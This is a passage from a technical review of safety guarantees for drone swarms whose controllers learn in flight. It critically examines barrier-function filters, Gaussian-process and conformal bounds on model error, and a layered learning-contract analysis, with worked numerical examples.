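The 3.4 m total assumes that the closing speed does not rise during the delay and that both drones brake. If both learned controllers are accelerating the drones towards each other at 3 m/s² during the delay, and the model error adds 1 m/s² to each, the drones are closing at 4.8 m/s when braking starts, and the total is 4.3 m. If the neighbour holds its speed instead of braking, the first drone alone needs 4.0 m to bring the closing speed to zero, and the total is 5.4 m.

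The required spacing limits how densely a swarm can fly. On a level square grid with 3.4 m spacing, thirty drones take up 347 m². With a perfect model and no delay, the spacing would be 2.33 m and the area 163 m², so model error and delay together more than halve the density. Halving the model error would reduce the spacing between each pair by 0.4 m, as much as removing the delay. The drones can fly that much closer only if they have intervals for the model's error that are updated in flight. *Neural Barriers* (2026) builds a learned model into a higher-order barrier and gives a probabilistic safety guarantee.

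How densely a swarm can fly depends on how fast its drones approach one another, so drones that all fly in the same direction at the same speed can fly much closer together. In the 1.60 m lanes calculated earlier, the budget allows neighbours to approach each other at 1.8 m/s at most. The filter also slows drones that would have missed each other. Suppose two searchers in lanes 1.6 m apart fly in opposite directions at 2 m/s each. When they are 2.3 m apart, the distance between them is shrinking at 2.9 m/s, for which the budget requires 2.32 m, so the filter has already begun to intervene even though the drones would have passed 1.6 m apart.

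### When no command is left

A drone in a crowd has to satisfy many constraints at once, and these can conflict. If one neighbour closes in from the left and another from the right, one constraint might require the drone to accelerate right at 1 m/s² or more, and the other to accelerate left at 1 m/s² or more. No command can satisfy both, however strong the motors are.

Zhong and colleagues show why this gets worse as the swarm grows. A swarm of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise constraints but only 3n control inputs, so the constraints outnumber the inputs once there are eight or more drones. Thirty drones have 435 constraints and 90 inputs. They add a condition that steers each drone so that its neighbours all lie in roughly the same direction, which keeps the pairwise constraints compatible. This makes conflicts rarer, but they can still occur because the filter may violate the added condition,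 subject to a penalty.

They simulated two groups of drones flying head-on at each other, with 100 runs per swarm size, and counted the drones that reached their destinations without a collision:

| Drones | Arrived, equal-share filter | Arrived, with the extra condition | Steps without a command per drone, equal-share filter | Steps without a command per drone, with the extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
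| 50 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 65 | 59 |
| 100 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 141 | 112 |
| 150 | 89.1% | 95.6% | 215 | 164 |

Even with the extra condition, about 7 of 150 drones failed. In flight tests with four, six and eight small drones, none collided.

Limited thrust can also cause conflicts between constraints, and these can develop quickly. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how close a drone is to having no admissible command that satisfies every constraint. They find the slack in the tightest constraint for each admissible command, and the margin is the largest of these slacks. A negative margin means that no admissible command satisfies them all. In one simulation, a single 0.5 s step under the ordinary filter reduced the margin from 12.0 to −0.19 m/s², although the drone could then still have satisfied either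 of its two constraints alone.

Their controller predicts the margin one step ahead for nine candidate commands. Of those that leave enough margin, it picks the one closest to the filter's choice. They tested it on four simulated drones that had to reach a ship while staying at least 10 m apart and within radio range of one another and of two fixed stations. The plain filter had no allowed command left about 32 seconds into the flight in all 20 runs, when the critical link was still some 20 m inside its 850 m limit. With the margin prediction, all 20 runs finished. However, the drones in those runs never came within 399 m of each other, so the conflict was over radio range and the result is little evidence of how the controller would perform in crowded flight. Predicting one step ahead also cannot guarantee that an allowed command will exist two steps later.

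A drone needs a fallback when no available command satisfies its safety filter. In the 2019 work on probabilistic barrier certificates, the robots brake to a standstill, which can leave them permanently blocking one another. Switching to a separate backup controller is a more general fallback.

### Barriers for swarms that adapt

*Safe and Stable Formation Control with Autonomous Multi-Agents Using Adaptive Control* (Solano-Castellanos, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2024) combines a barrier filter with adaptive formation control. The filter acts on an idealised reference model of each agent, and an adaptive controller makes the real agent follow that model. The filter's buffer shrinks as the controller adapts, which gradually gives the agents more room. In simulation, four agents reached their formation while avoiding unsafe regions. The method does not address collisions between agents, although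 it could include pairwise constraints. This is a large omission for the search swarm, because with those constraints each pair's buffer would have to cover the adaptation errors of both drones.

Naeem and Haque (2026), in *A Barrier-Modulated Architecture for Safe Affine Formation Control*, do treat pairs of drones, and with unknown parameters in the dynamics. Near a neighbour their controller fades out the formation command and adds a safety command, which is either a fixed repulsive force or the output of a neural network that learns online. They prove that both versions prevent collisions. For the repulsive force, the proof requires

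8κμD²/ε² > 4R(U + Θ + U′) + γ²(R² − D²)

Here κ, μ, ε and γ are design constants, R is the sensing radius, and U, Θ and U′ are limits on the formation command, the unknown forces and the repulsion from other drones.

With D = 1 m, R = 5 m, U = 3 m/s², Θ = 1 m/s², γ = 2 per second, and no third drone nearby (so U′ = 0), the right-hand side is 176. The left-hand side is 4D times the repulsive acceleration at the minimum distance, so each drone must be able to accelerate away from the other at more than 44 m/s². That is about 4.5 times gravity and 15 times the 3 m/s² in the separation budget. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a weaker force may well work in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

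Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) train the barrier function itself in *GCBF+*, using a graph neural network that takes in a varying number of neighbours and gives each drone one barrier value. A neighbour's influence fades to zero at the edge of the sensing radius, so the value does not jump when a drone comes into range. They prove that one valid barrier of this kind certifies a swarm of any size. To allow for limited thrust, they train the network to treat a state as safe only if a simulation from it stays collision-free for a set number of steps, 32 in most of their tests.

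Zhang and colleagues trained on 8 agents and tested on up to 1,024. With simple linear dynamics, more than 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without collision among 128 obstacles. The rate was over 55% in complex settings with nonlinear dynamics, such as a simulated Crazyflie. Fewer agents reached their goals as density rose, perhaps because they blocked one another. Hand-designed barriers with shared responsibility for avoiding collisions did worse. With k = 0.1, they were about as safe but stopped many agents from reaching their goals. With k = 1, the commands hit the control limits and collisions increased. Zhang and colleagues also flew a group of eight Crazyflies that swapped places.

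The guarantee requires the trained network to be a valid barrier, but training enforces this only on sampled states. Garg and colleagues credit filters with guarantees in both theory and practice, but learned barriers only in theory. Formally checking a learned barrier is a separate task. Each drone also relies on its neighbours following the policy used in training. If thirty drones each keep adapting their own policies, they break that assumption within seconds. The swarm could not simply repeat the training in flight, because it took about 3 hours on a desktop computer. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds geometric symmetry into the networks and tests them on larger swarms without retraining, but it too learns the barrier before the flight.

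*Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) treats a very large swarm as a probability distribution over space and puts barrier conditions on that distribution instead of on pairs of drones. The rules for individual drones match the theory in the limit of very many drones, and thirty drones is far from that limit. A cap on density also does not by itself keep any particular pair apart.

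### What survives limited thrust, sampling and delay

Most barrier proofs assume that the filter corrects the command continuously. A real filter acts at intervals, and the drone holds each command until the next one, so the separation margin must cover the interval as extra delay. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, a 10 ms interval adds 4 cm to the margin. The 40.4 ms that Toumieh and colleagues recorded as their controller's worst case would add 16 cm, and Yang and He's 0.5 s step would add 2 m.

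Zhong and colleagues gave 150 simulated drones information that was 1 to 5 seconds old. In the head-on test and in one where all drones converged on a point, the success rate fell only from about 96% to a little over 92%. It fell noticeably more when two rings of drones flew directly at each other. The drones flew at no more than 3 m/s and had hundreds of metres to react. A 5 s delay at 4 m/s would account for 20 m of the search swarm's budget.

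Luo, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Control-Certified Wireless Resource Allocation for Digital-Twin-Enabled UAV Swarms*, address delay through the choice of message routes. A ground station steers their simulated drones by radio, through messages relayed from drone to drone. For each possible route, the scheduler calculates limits on the delay, the chance of delivery and the time between successful exchanges. It accepts a route only if, under those limits, an energy-like measure of tracking error does not grow on average. A drone without an acceptable route holds its course if that is still safe, and otherwise enters a local safe mode. The result protects each drone's corridor around its reference but includes no pairwise barrier. It also assumes that a drone reaches a commanded velocity instantly, so it ignores braking distance.

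| Work | Limited thrust | Sampling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Guarantee holds for one pair | Needs extra margin | Needs extra margin |
| Rahmadiansah | Holds while a command exists | Not covered | Not covered |
| Yang and He | Checked one step ahead | Checked at each sample | Not covered |
| Naeem and Haque | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Zhang and colleagues | Holds if the trained barrier is valid | Not covered | Not covered |
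| Luo and colleagues | Not covered | Holds on average, for tracking | Holds on average, for tracking |

For two drones alone, the separation guarantee can hold despite model error, limited braking and delay. The drones must keep the full budget distance, calculated with the sampling interval added to the delay and the worst-case closing speed, and the assumed limits on model error, braking and delay must be correct. The guarantee does not extend to a drone with several neighbours, because none of these works proves that it will always have an admissible command.

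## Measuring the learned model's error during flight

The separation budget for two drones assumed that each drone's learned model is wrong by at most 1 m/s², and the tracking bound assumed a known limit r on the same kind of error, but neither calculation includes a way to find the limit. A drone can compare its model with its sensor readings only at states it has already visited, while the safety filter needs a limit on the error at the next state. Engineers can assume that the residual is smooth and calculate how much it could vary between measurements, as Gaussian processes do. Or they can collect the model's recent errors and assume that the next one will be similar, which is the idea behind conformal prediction.

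### Confidence bounds from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel, a function that sets how closely the residuals at two states should resemble each other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

where s is the typical size of the residual and ℓ is the distance over which it changes. Once the drone has measured residuals y at some states, the process gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for any state x:

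μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the visited states, K holds the values between every pair of visited states, and λ is the assumed variance of the sensor noise.

Suppose s is 1 m/s², ℓ is 2 m, the noise is 0.1 m/s², and the drone has measured the residual at one point of its lane. Then σ is 0.10 m/s² at that point, 0.80 m/s² two metres away and 0.99 m/s² four metres away. This σ grows with distance from the data, whereas an adaptive controller with fixed basis functions can be badly wrong outside the conditions it has flown in without any indication of the error.

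However, σ describes a random function drawn from the process, and the real residual f is one fixed function that may look nothing like such a draw. A safety argument needs a multiplier β for which

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x)

holds at all states and after all updates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derived one that a computer can evaluate from the flight data. For λ no larger than 1 it is

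β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

where R measures the spread of the real sensor noise and B is an upper limit on the norm of the residual. This is the norm of the kernel's own function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space), and it is large for functions that change quickly compared with ℓ. Suppose a ridge shelters part of the lane, and the residual goes from +1 m/s² in the shelter to −1 m/s² in the wind. With the kernel above, the norm is at least 1.4 if the change takes 6 m, and at least 20 if it takes 0.2 m.

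No amount of flight data can determine B, because two residuals can agree at every point the drone has visited while one changes sharply between two of those points and so has a far larger norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call the need to know B a central obstacle to real-world use, because engineers can rarely derive it from prior knowledge.

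### Heuristic multipliers

Engineers usually replace the rigorous β with a rule of thumb. SafeOpt, for example, lets a robot tune its own controller through trials while avoiding settings that look unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used a heuristic β and so lost the method's safety guarantee. The follow-up *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the warning for control engineers.

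A typical heuristic is β = 2. If the residual were a draw from the Gaussian process, the resulting interval would contain it about 95% of the time at any single state. This doesn't guarantee 95% coverage over a whole lane at once, or even at a single state if the kernel is wrong.

Fiedler and colleagues offer two fixes. The first is to use the rigorous β in the algorithm, which restores the guarantee if B is known. The second, LoSBO, bases its safety guarantee on a Lipschitz constant and does not need B. In their numerical tests, LoSBO stayed safe, and it outperformed the state-of-the-art method on several classes of functions.

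A Lipschitz constant is easier to connect with physics, but the ridge is a problem here too. If the residual changes by 2 m/s² over 6 m, it stays within 1 m/s² of a measured value for the next 3 m of flight. If the same change happens over 0.2 m, that bound holds for only 10 cm.

### Gaussian processes on several robots

*Safe Online Learning-based Formation Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Gaussian Processes* (Beckers, Hirche and Colombo, 2021) simulated four agents that had to form a square while unknown forces pushed two of them. The agents started without data, added a measurement every 0.2 s, refitted their models every 0.4 s and stopped learning after 2.6 s. They settled close to the square, which they had failed to form without learning. Each agent used only its own data and the distances to its neighbours.

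The theorem gives an ultimate bound of √2 times the largest value of the model-error limit. It relies on an older formula for β:

β = √(2B² + 300·g·ln³((m + 1)/δ′))

where m is the number of measurements, δ′ is the failure probability allowed for each output of the model, and g is the information gain, a measure of how much m + 1 measurements could reveal. Beckers and colleagues do not report the value of β in their simulation, but it is easy to estimate. With 13 measurements, eight outputs and 99% confidence overall, β is at least 490 even if g is only 1 and B is negligible.

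The table compares this with the tighter formula for the same confidence and information gain. The last column gives the σ at which β·σ falls to the 1 m/s² in the separation budget.

| Choice of β | β | Required σ |
|---|---|---|
| Older formula | 490 or more | 0.002 m/s² |
| Tighter formula, B = 20 | 24 | 0.04 m/s² |
| Tighter formula, B = 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.19 m/s² |
| Heuristic | 2 | 0.5 m/s² |

If each measured residual has noise of 0.5 m/s², reducing σ to 0.04 m/s² takes roughly 150 measurements near the same state, which is feasible. Reducing σ to 0.002 m/s² takes about 60,000 measurements, and β would have grown in the meantime.

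Three assumptions made by Beckers and colleagues fit a search swarm badly. First, they assume that the norm is finite, and call this a mild condition because a suitable kernel can approximate any continuous function. But a function that the kernel can approximate may still have an infinite norm, and even a finite norm may be unknown. Second, they assume that the force on an agent depends only on its own position and velocity, which excludes downwash from a neighbour. Third, they assume that learning stops at some point, which they consider harmless because the unknown force does not change with time, but wind does change.

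Their simulation also refits the kernel's parameters at every update, although the bound holds for a fixed kernel. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) covers this case, but with a larger multiplier. The multiplier contains the term 2‖y‖/σₙ, where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of all measurements and σₙ is the noise. For 100 measured residuals of about 1 m/s² and noise of 0.1 m/s², that term alone is 200.

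The older formula has nevertheless spread. *Safety-guarantees with data-driven controls based on Gaussian processes for quadrotors UAVs*, by Colombo, uses it for flocking, where agents also match their velocities. In 2026, Colombo and colleagues still assumed a limit on the norm for a single quadrotor.

Yuan and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Safe Learning and Planning for Multi-robot Systems*, avoid the norm by assuming that the disturbance really is a draw from a known Gaussian process. Their robots learn the wind as they move, and robots with lower priority plan around those with higher priority. They prove that n robots stay safe for a whole mission of N planning rounds with probability at least

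1 − N·n·|X|·|U|·exp(−β²/2)

where |X| and |U| are the numbers of states and commands on the planning grid. (They write γ for β.)

Their simulations had up to eight boats moving at 0.5 m/s, 200 rounds, five steering commands and about two billion states on the grid as they define it. They set β to 1. The formula then guarantees a probability of at least minus ten trillion, which is vacuous because no probability is below zero. Limiting the risk to 1% would require β of about 8.4. Before any learning, σ could be as large as 0.05 m/s, so at that β the boats would have had to allow for errors of 0.42 m/s, most of their speed.

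Across 30,000 simulated cases, the boats still arrived safely more often than boats that ignored the wind or allowed for a fixed amount of it, and nearly as often as boats that knew the wind exactly. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from the simulations rather than the theorem.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no kernel and works with any model, including a neural network. The drone stores the model's most recent errors, sorts them and uses one of the largest as its limit. With 99 stored errors, the next error is no larger than the 95th smallest of them with probability at least 95%. The only condition is that the 99 stored errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of these 100 errors is equally likely.

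With n stored errors, the confidence can be at most n/(n + 1), because the next error has a chance of up to 1 in n + 1 of being larger than all of them.

Errors in flight are not exchangeable. Neighbouring samples resemble each other, and a gust makes recent errors larger than old ones. A weighted version therefore gives an error from i steps ago the weight ρ^i, with ρ slightly below 1, so that old errors fade. The method also adds an imaginary infinite error with weight 1, which stands for the unknown next error. The real errors then hold this share of the total weight:

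S/(S + 1), with S = ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ

Since S is always less than ρ/(1 − ρ), the share is always less than ρ. The limit is therefore infinite for any confidence of ρ or more, however long the drone has been flying. With ρ = 0.99, a sample loses half its weight in 0.7 s at 100 samples per second, and the limit is infinite at 99% confidence.

### Neural Barriers in simulation

*Neural Barriers* combines a learned residual with weighted conformal prediction. A neural network relearns the residual from recent flight data twice a second, and the system updates the interval around the network's prediction ten times a second. A safety filter corrects the drone's command 100 times a second, assuming the worst residual within the current interval. The system clears its stored errors whenever it gets a new network, so it evaluates each network only on data that network wasn't trained on.

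The drone never observes the true residual, so it needs a substitute to calculate the model's errors. A simple one is a residual calculated from the change in state between two samples. The resulting interval is approximate because sensor noise and the time between samples both distort it.

The alternative starts from q, a conformal limit on the error in the predicted state, and converts it into a limit on the error in the residual:

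‖d̂ − d‖ ≤ ½(L_t·l_t + L_h·l_h) + (L_h + 2)·q

where d is the true residual and d̂ the learned one, L_t and L_h are their Lipschitz constants, and l_t and l_h limit how fast the real and predicted states change. The designers can hold L_h down inside the network, but L_t belongs to the wind. A method that seemed to need no assumption about smoothness turns out to need one after all.

The derivation also has a gap. The proof takes q to be the error at two moments one second apart, along a prediction from a single starting state, but the algorithm measures q over one sampling interval, which is 0.01 s in the simulations. In that time, a model error of 1 m/s² shifts the predicted velocity by only 0.01 m/s, so q is tiny and the Lipschitz term has to cover nearly the whole error. It did in the simulations, but the proof does not show that it always will.

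The simulated robot had to follow a circle of radius 2 m that lay inside a forbidden sphere of radius 3 m, so the best it could do was to skim the sphere's surface. The target confidence was 60%, because higher levels made the robot too cautious at the start. These are the averages over 10 trials with a disturbance that kept switching between pulling the robot in and pushing it away:

| Filter | Mean distance from the sphere | Time inside the sphere | Steps with the true residual in the interval |
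|---|---|---|---|
| Robust filter, no learned model | 1.59 m | 0% | 100% |
| Learned model, approximate interval | 0.36 m | 0% | 64% |
| Learned model, interval from the theorem | 2.62 m | 0% | 97% |
| Tuned linear adaptive model | 0.28 m | 42.5% | not reported |

With the approximate interval, learning let the robot fly much closer without a violation. With the theorem's interval, the robot stayed further away than it did with a robust filter that learned no model, except under steady disturbances. There, its mean distance was 1.10 m against the robust filter's 1.61 m for a constant pull, and 1.45 m against 2.96 m for a constant push.

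In the successful runs with the approximate interval, the true residual was outside the interval about a third of the time, yet the robot never entered the sphere. The stated probability therefore cannot explain the safe flights. More likely, the filter starts to brake early and a brief miss uses up only part of its slack. Coverage reached the target only after about 10 s of data, and in some tests with several obstacles it ended slightly below the target, at 57% and 58%.

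### Neural Barriers in flight

For the flight tests the team raised the confidence to 90% to prevent collisions, and used the approximate interval. A 38 g quadrotor flew a figure-of-eight in a wind of 7.6 m/s from three box fans, with orders to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles on its path. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, and a laptop served as the base station. The store of errors held at most 120 samples, about one second of flight. These are averages over five trials:

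| Filter | Time inside the 1 m margin | Mean distance from the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Robust filter, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Online learning, first training after about 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Online learning, first training after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Trained on 150 s of earlier flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Trained on a further 150 s | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

Every learning version flew closer than the robust filter did and broke the margin more often. More training did not always help: the second round of pretraining brought the drone closer and more than tripled its time inside the margin. The early-start version went deepest, averaging about 12 cm inside the margin at its worst moment. A searcher that spent 0.38% of a 25-minute flight inside its margin would be there for nearly 6 s.

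The interval still seems worth having. Its predecessor, *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025), put the learned model into the filter with no allowance for the model's error. In wind of 5 m/s, the drone spent 35.3% of the time inside its forbidden region when it learned online, 15.9% when it had trained beforehand, and 31.1% with a filter that did not learn. The flight path was different, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large.

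### From one step to a whole flight

A 90% interval covers the next error with 90% probability, but the rescue team wants to know the probability that nothing goes wrong before landing. At 100 steps a second, a 25-minute flight has 150,000 steps. The simplest way to connect the two is the union bound, by which the chance of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step. For a 1% risk over the flight, each step may miss with a probability of

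0.01 / 150,000 ≈ 0.000000067

or about 7 in 100 million. By the n/(n + 1) rule, this takes some 15 million stored errors, and the drone had room for 120. Even at the highest confidence that 120 errors support, 99.2%, the union bound puts the risk at 1,240, which is vacuous for a probability. At 90% it gives 15,000.

A longer memory does not solve the problem, because at 100 samples a second, 15 million errors take almost 42 hours to collect, and no wind stays the same for that long. If the drone uses decaying weights, ρ has to be within 7 parts in 100 million of 1, so the weights would hardly decay.

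The union bound is pessimistic because it treats every miss as a failure, even though misses come in clusters. Engineers could instead record only the largest model error in each of 99 flights. The next flight's largest error would then stay below the highest of these with 99% probability. This works even when the model learns in flight, if every flight starts from the same weights and uses the same learning rule. But 99 flights of 25 minutes again take about 41 hours, all of them have to be exchangeable with the next mission, and a limit that covers the worst moment of 99 flights may be too wide to be useful.

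Clustered misses matter more for safety than scattered ones. With 120 stored errors and a 90% level, the limit rises only after a sudden gust has produced about 12 large errors, which takes 0.1 s. The next interval update can take another 0.1 s. If the gust adds 3 m/s² of acceleration that the model does not predict, the drone gains 0.6 m/s and moves 6 cm in those 0.2 s. The decaying weights shorten the delay somewhat. A separation margin can absorb this error if the engineer has allowed for it.

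### Several drones at once

The conformal filter and its 2025 predecessor each flew on one drone at a time. The predecessor lists close flight in large swarms as future work, along with the probabilistic guarantee that *Neural Barriers* has since provided.

The separation budget for a pair of drones relies on two intervals, one for each drone. If each interval holds with 90% probability, both hold with at least 80% probability. In a swarm of thirty drones whose intervals failed independently, all thirty would hold together at only about 4% of steps.

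Neighbours also change the errors themselves. Suppose a searcher crosses under another drone at 2 m/s, through downwash 0.5 m wide. It is in the downwash for 0.25 s, but its interval may take 0.2 s to widen. The filter would use a calm-air limit for most of the crossing and keep the wide limit for a while after the searcher had left.

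## Contracts that limit how far learning can move a swarm's parameters

A contract limits the learning itself, whereas a safety filter or an error interval lets the drones learn freely and corrects what they do. If no controller can change by more than a set amount in two seconds, an engineer can calculate how outdated a neighbouring drone's assumptions about that controller may have become. Bychkov attempts this in a March 2026 analysis of a swarm that learns on three levels at once.

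### Three kinds of learning in one loop

On the lowest level, each drone's controller is a small neural network that changes its own weights w every 20 ms by a Hebbian rule:

Δw = η·s·(a₁·x∘y + a₂·x + a₃·y + δ·w)

Here x and y are the activity at the two ends of the connections, x∘y is their element-by-element product, η is the learning rate, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are fixed settings. Because δ is negative, the last term pulls every weight back towards zero, like the leakage term in Neural-Fly. The factor s is a signal from the level above that speeds up or slows down learning.

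At the middle level, a graph neural network combines the embeddings of neighbouring drones, and a coordination policy uses the result to assign tasks and hold formations. Multi-agent reinforcement learning adjusts this policy every 2 s.

The top level updates every 20 s using meta-learning, which searches for settings that need only a few more learning steps to handle a new situation. In Bychkov's fuller description of the architecture, published in July 2026, this level tests candidate strategies in a simulation of the swarm that runs up to 1,000 times faster than real time.

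Suppose the coordination policy has learned that a certain embedding means a drone is struggling in the wind. The drone's weights then adapt, and the same wind produces a different embedding. The policy misinterprets it and sends back the wrong signal s, which changes how fast the drone's weights move next, even though the wind and the search area have not changed.

The full architecture has 22 contracts, of which the March analysis uses six:

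| What the contract limits | Condition |
|---|---|
| Weight step | No drone's weights move by more than Δ in one 20 ms tick |
| Safety weights | The weights that handle emergencies stay frozen |
| Policy update | No update moves the coordination policy by more than a set amount, in any state |
| Embedding error | The embeddings stay within ε of ideal ones, for all weights up to a maximum size |
| Adaptation time | A new strategy is ready before a deadline (4.5 s against 10 s in Bychkov's example) |
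| Meta-learning progress | The expected number of adaptation steps never rises |

The analysis measures policy changes in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of actions. If a policy changes by 0.01, the chance of any particular manoeuvre in a given state changes by at most one percentage point.

### From weight steps to policy changes

The contract on weight steps shortens any step longer than Δ. The weights therefore cannot move more than Δ per tick, whatever signal comes back, so the feedback loop can be treated as open in the proof.

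Two Lipschitz constants carry the limit upwards. If L_φ is the constant from weights to embeddings and L_π the one from embeddings to policy, then in one tick

embedding change ≤ L_φ·Δ

policy change ≤ L_π·L_φ·Δ

Coordination updates are 100 ticks apart, so the embeddings drift by at most 100·L_φ·Δ between updates. This is Bychkov's theorem on representation drift, which is proved simply by summing the drift over the ticks.

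The drift reaches the limit if all 100 steps point the same way. Bychkov expects much less, arguing that successive steps are correlated and can partly cancel. But correlation can also increase the drift. Independent random steps would add up to about 10Δ (√100 × Δ). In a steady wind, a drone senses nearly the same thing at every tick, so its steps may line up and total nearly 100Δ.

The July description requires L_π·L_φ·Δ to stay below the limit on a policy update, which wrongly compares a change over 20 ms with a limit that applies every 2 s. Over a full cycle, drifting embeddings could move the policy's behaviour 100 times as far as that condition suggests.

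The constant L_π also depends on how random the policy is. If a policy always picks the lane with the higher score, a tiny change in an embedding can switch its choice when the scores are nearly equal. The switch changes the policy's action distribution by 1 in total variation, the maximum possible, so no finite L_π exists. A policy that picks lanes at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the scores, has a finite L_π, but it grows as the randomness shrinks. Another of the 22 contracts requires exploration to fade to zero, which may remove the randomness that the proof needs.

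### A shorter proof that the weights stay bounded

The contract on embedding error holds only for weights up to a maximum size, so the analysis must include a proof that the weights stay below it. Bychkov shows that the squared length of the weight vector decreases when the weights are in a limited range just above A/|δ|, where A = |a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃|, but the argument fails for very large weights. Bychkov then takes A/|δ| + 1 as the limit, calling the added 1 a convenient constant without deriving it.

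There is a simpler route. Bychkov assumes that the activity vectors have length 1 at most, so the first three terms of the rule add up to A at most. Writing c for η·s·|δ|, one update gives

‖w_new‖ ≤ (1 − c)·‖w‖ + c·A/|δ|

If c lies between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the old length and A/|δ|, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. A weight vector that starts shorter than A/|δ| therefore stays shorter for the whole flight, and the limit doesn't need the added 1. The limit still holds if the clamp shortens the whole step, because the new weights then lie on the line between the old ones and the unclamped ones. If the clamp clips each weight separately, the same argument applies to each weight but gives a looser limit for the whole vector.

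The proof needs the decay term. Without it, the weights can grow and would eventually leave the range in which the contract on embedding error applies. This matters for the July description, whose Hebbian rule has a reward term but no decay term. Bychkov argues instead that without decay the steps, and with them the lost reward, would grow without limit. The formula for the step does not support this, because with δ = 0 the longest possible step is η·s·A, which is constant, and the clamp would limit it anyway.

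### The limit on lost reward

The theorem on total error concerns suboptimality, so even a small bound would not rule out a collision. It limits J* − J, the reward lost by comparison with the best possible settings on all three levels, to the sum of three terms. One covers the effect of a single weight step, one the drift over a coordination cycle, and one a meta-learning update. The coordination term is the largest in Bychkov's examples:

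2·H·R·L_π·(L_G·√N·100·L_φ·Δ + ε)

N is the number of drones, L_G is the Lipschitz constant of the graph network, R is the largest reward per step, and H is the effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that the calculation counts. The √N comes from allowing every drone to read messages from all the others.

To convert a change in policy into a change in reward, the proof requires a Markov decision process, a model in which the rewards and the probabilities of each action's outcomes are fixed. No such model describes the swarm, because the drones keep learning. Bychkov therefore assumes that a fixed reference process exists in which any drift in the embeddings reduces reward at least as much as it does in the real swarm. Bychkov calls this assumption (A8) central and lists it among the limitations.

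A drone's weights are an input to the coordination policy, but they also control how the drone flies. If learning makes a searcher turn more sharply, the same coordination command leads somewhere else, even if the policy has not changed. The proof accounts only for the effect through the embeddings, so under A8 the reference process has to account for this direct effect too. The rewards in that process may need to be arbitrarily large to do so, and the bound would have to use them in place of the swarm's own R.

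The effective horizon is the smallest of three numbers: the usual 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on later rewards; the number of coordination updates between meta-updates; and the length of a mission phase. Bychkov calls it a heuristic. Using the second number assumes that a meta-update erases the consequences of earlier errors, which Bychkov leaves unproved. The numbers are also in different units. With γ = 0.99, the first is 100 decisions, while the second is 10 update cycles, each containing a batch of decisions. If the policy decides every 0.1 s, ten cycles contain 200 decisions, so the smaller number is 100 rather than 10.

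### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

The lemma behind the coordination term is wrong for a different reason. Its proof assumes that two policies that differ by at most κ in every state lose at most 2·κ·R per decision, and so 2·H·κ·R over H decisions. This bound would hold if both policies visited the same states, but a different action leads to a different state, and later decisions start from there.

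Suppose a drone earns 1 for every decision while it has a radio link to its neighbours and −1 once it has lost the link for good. The old policy never loses the link, while the new one loses it with probability 0.001 at each decision, so κ = 0.001. Over ten decisions, the lemma's limit on the drop in expected total reward is 0.02, but the actual drop is 0.11. In general, the correct limit is H·(H + 1)·κ·R, which is (H + 1)/2 times the lemma's limit.

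Research on imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert, shows the same effect. Xu, Li and Yu (2019) prove in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* that the loss is at most 2R/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation between the two policies. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of decisions that count, and the other from the growing difference between the states the two policies visit. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) give a three-state example in which the loss does grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so no proof can remove the squared factor in general. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) has the same squared factor in a bound on how much a change in one agent's policy can alter the other agents' returns.

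Bychkov's term for a single weight step multiplies one factor of 1/(1 − γ) by the gradient of the value function, which Bychkov sets to 1. The bound by Xu and colleagues would replace that 1 with R/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and R = 1.

### Does the loss accumulate?

The theorem would have a more basic problem even with the correct horizon. Each term limits how much reward the swarm loses through a change since some earlier moment, but the theorem is stated as a limit on the distance from the best possible policy. That limit follows only if the swarm was already near-optimal at the earlier moment, which the analysis does not show.

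The gap is easy to see when all learning rates and the clamp are zero and the embeddings are perfect. The three terms are then zero, so the theorem implies that any frozen policy is optimal, including one that sends all thirty drones down the same lane.

The theorem on non-accumulation has the same gap. Bychkov argues that the sum of the three terms does not grow with time because each term is made of constants. But the theorem on total error already states the same bound for every moment, so the new theorem adds nothing. Bychkov does say that the new theorem allows the error to oscillate, wander slowly or grow steadily up to the bound.

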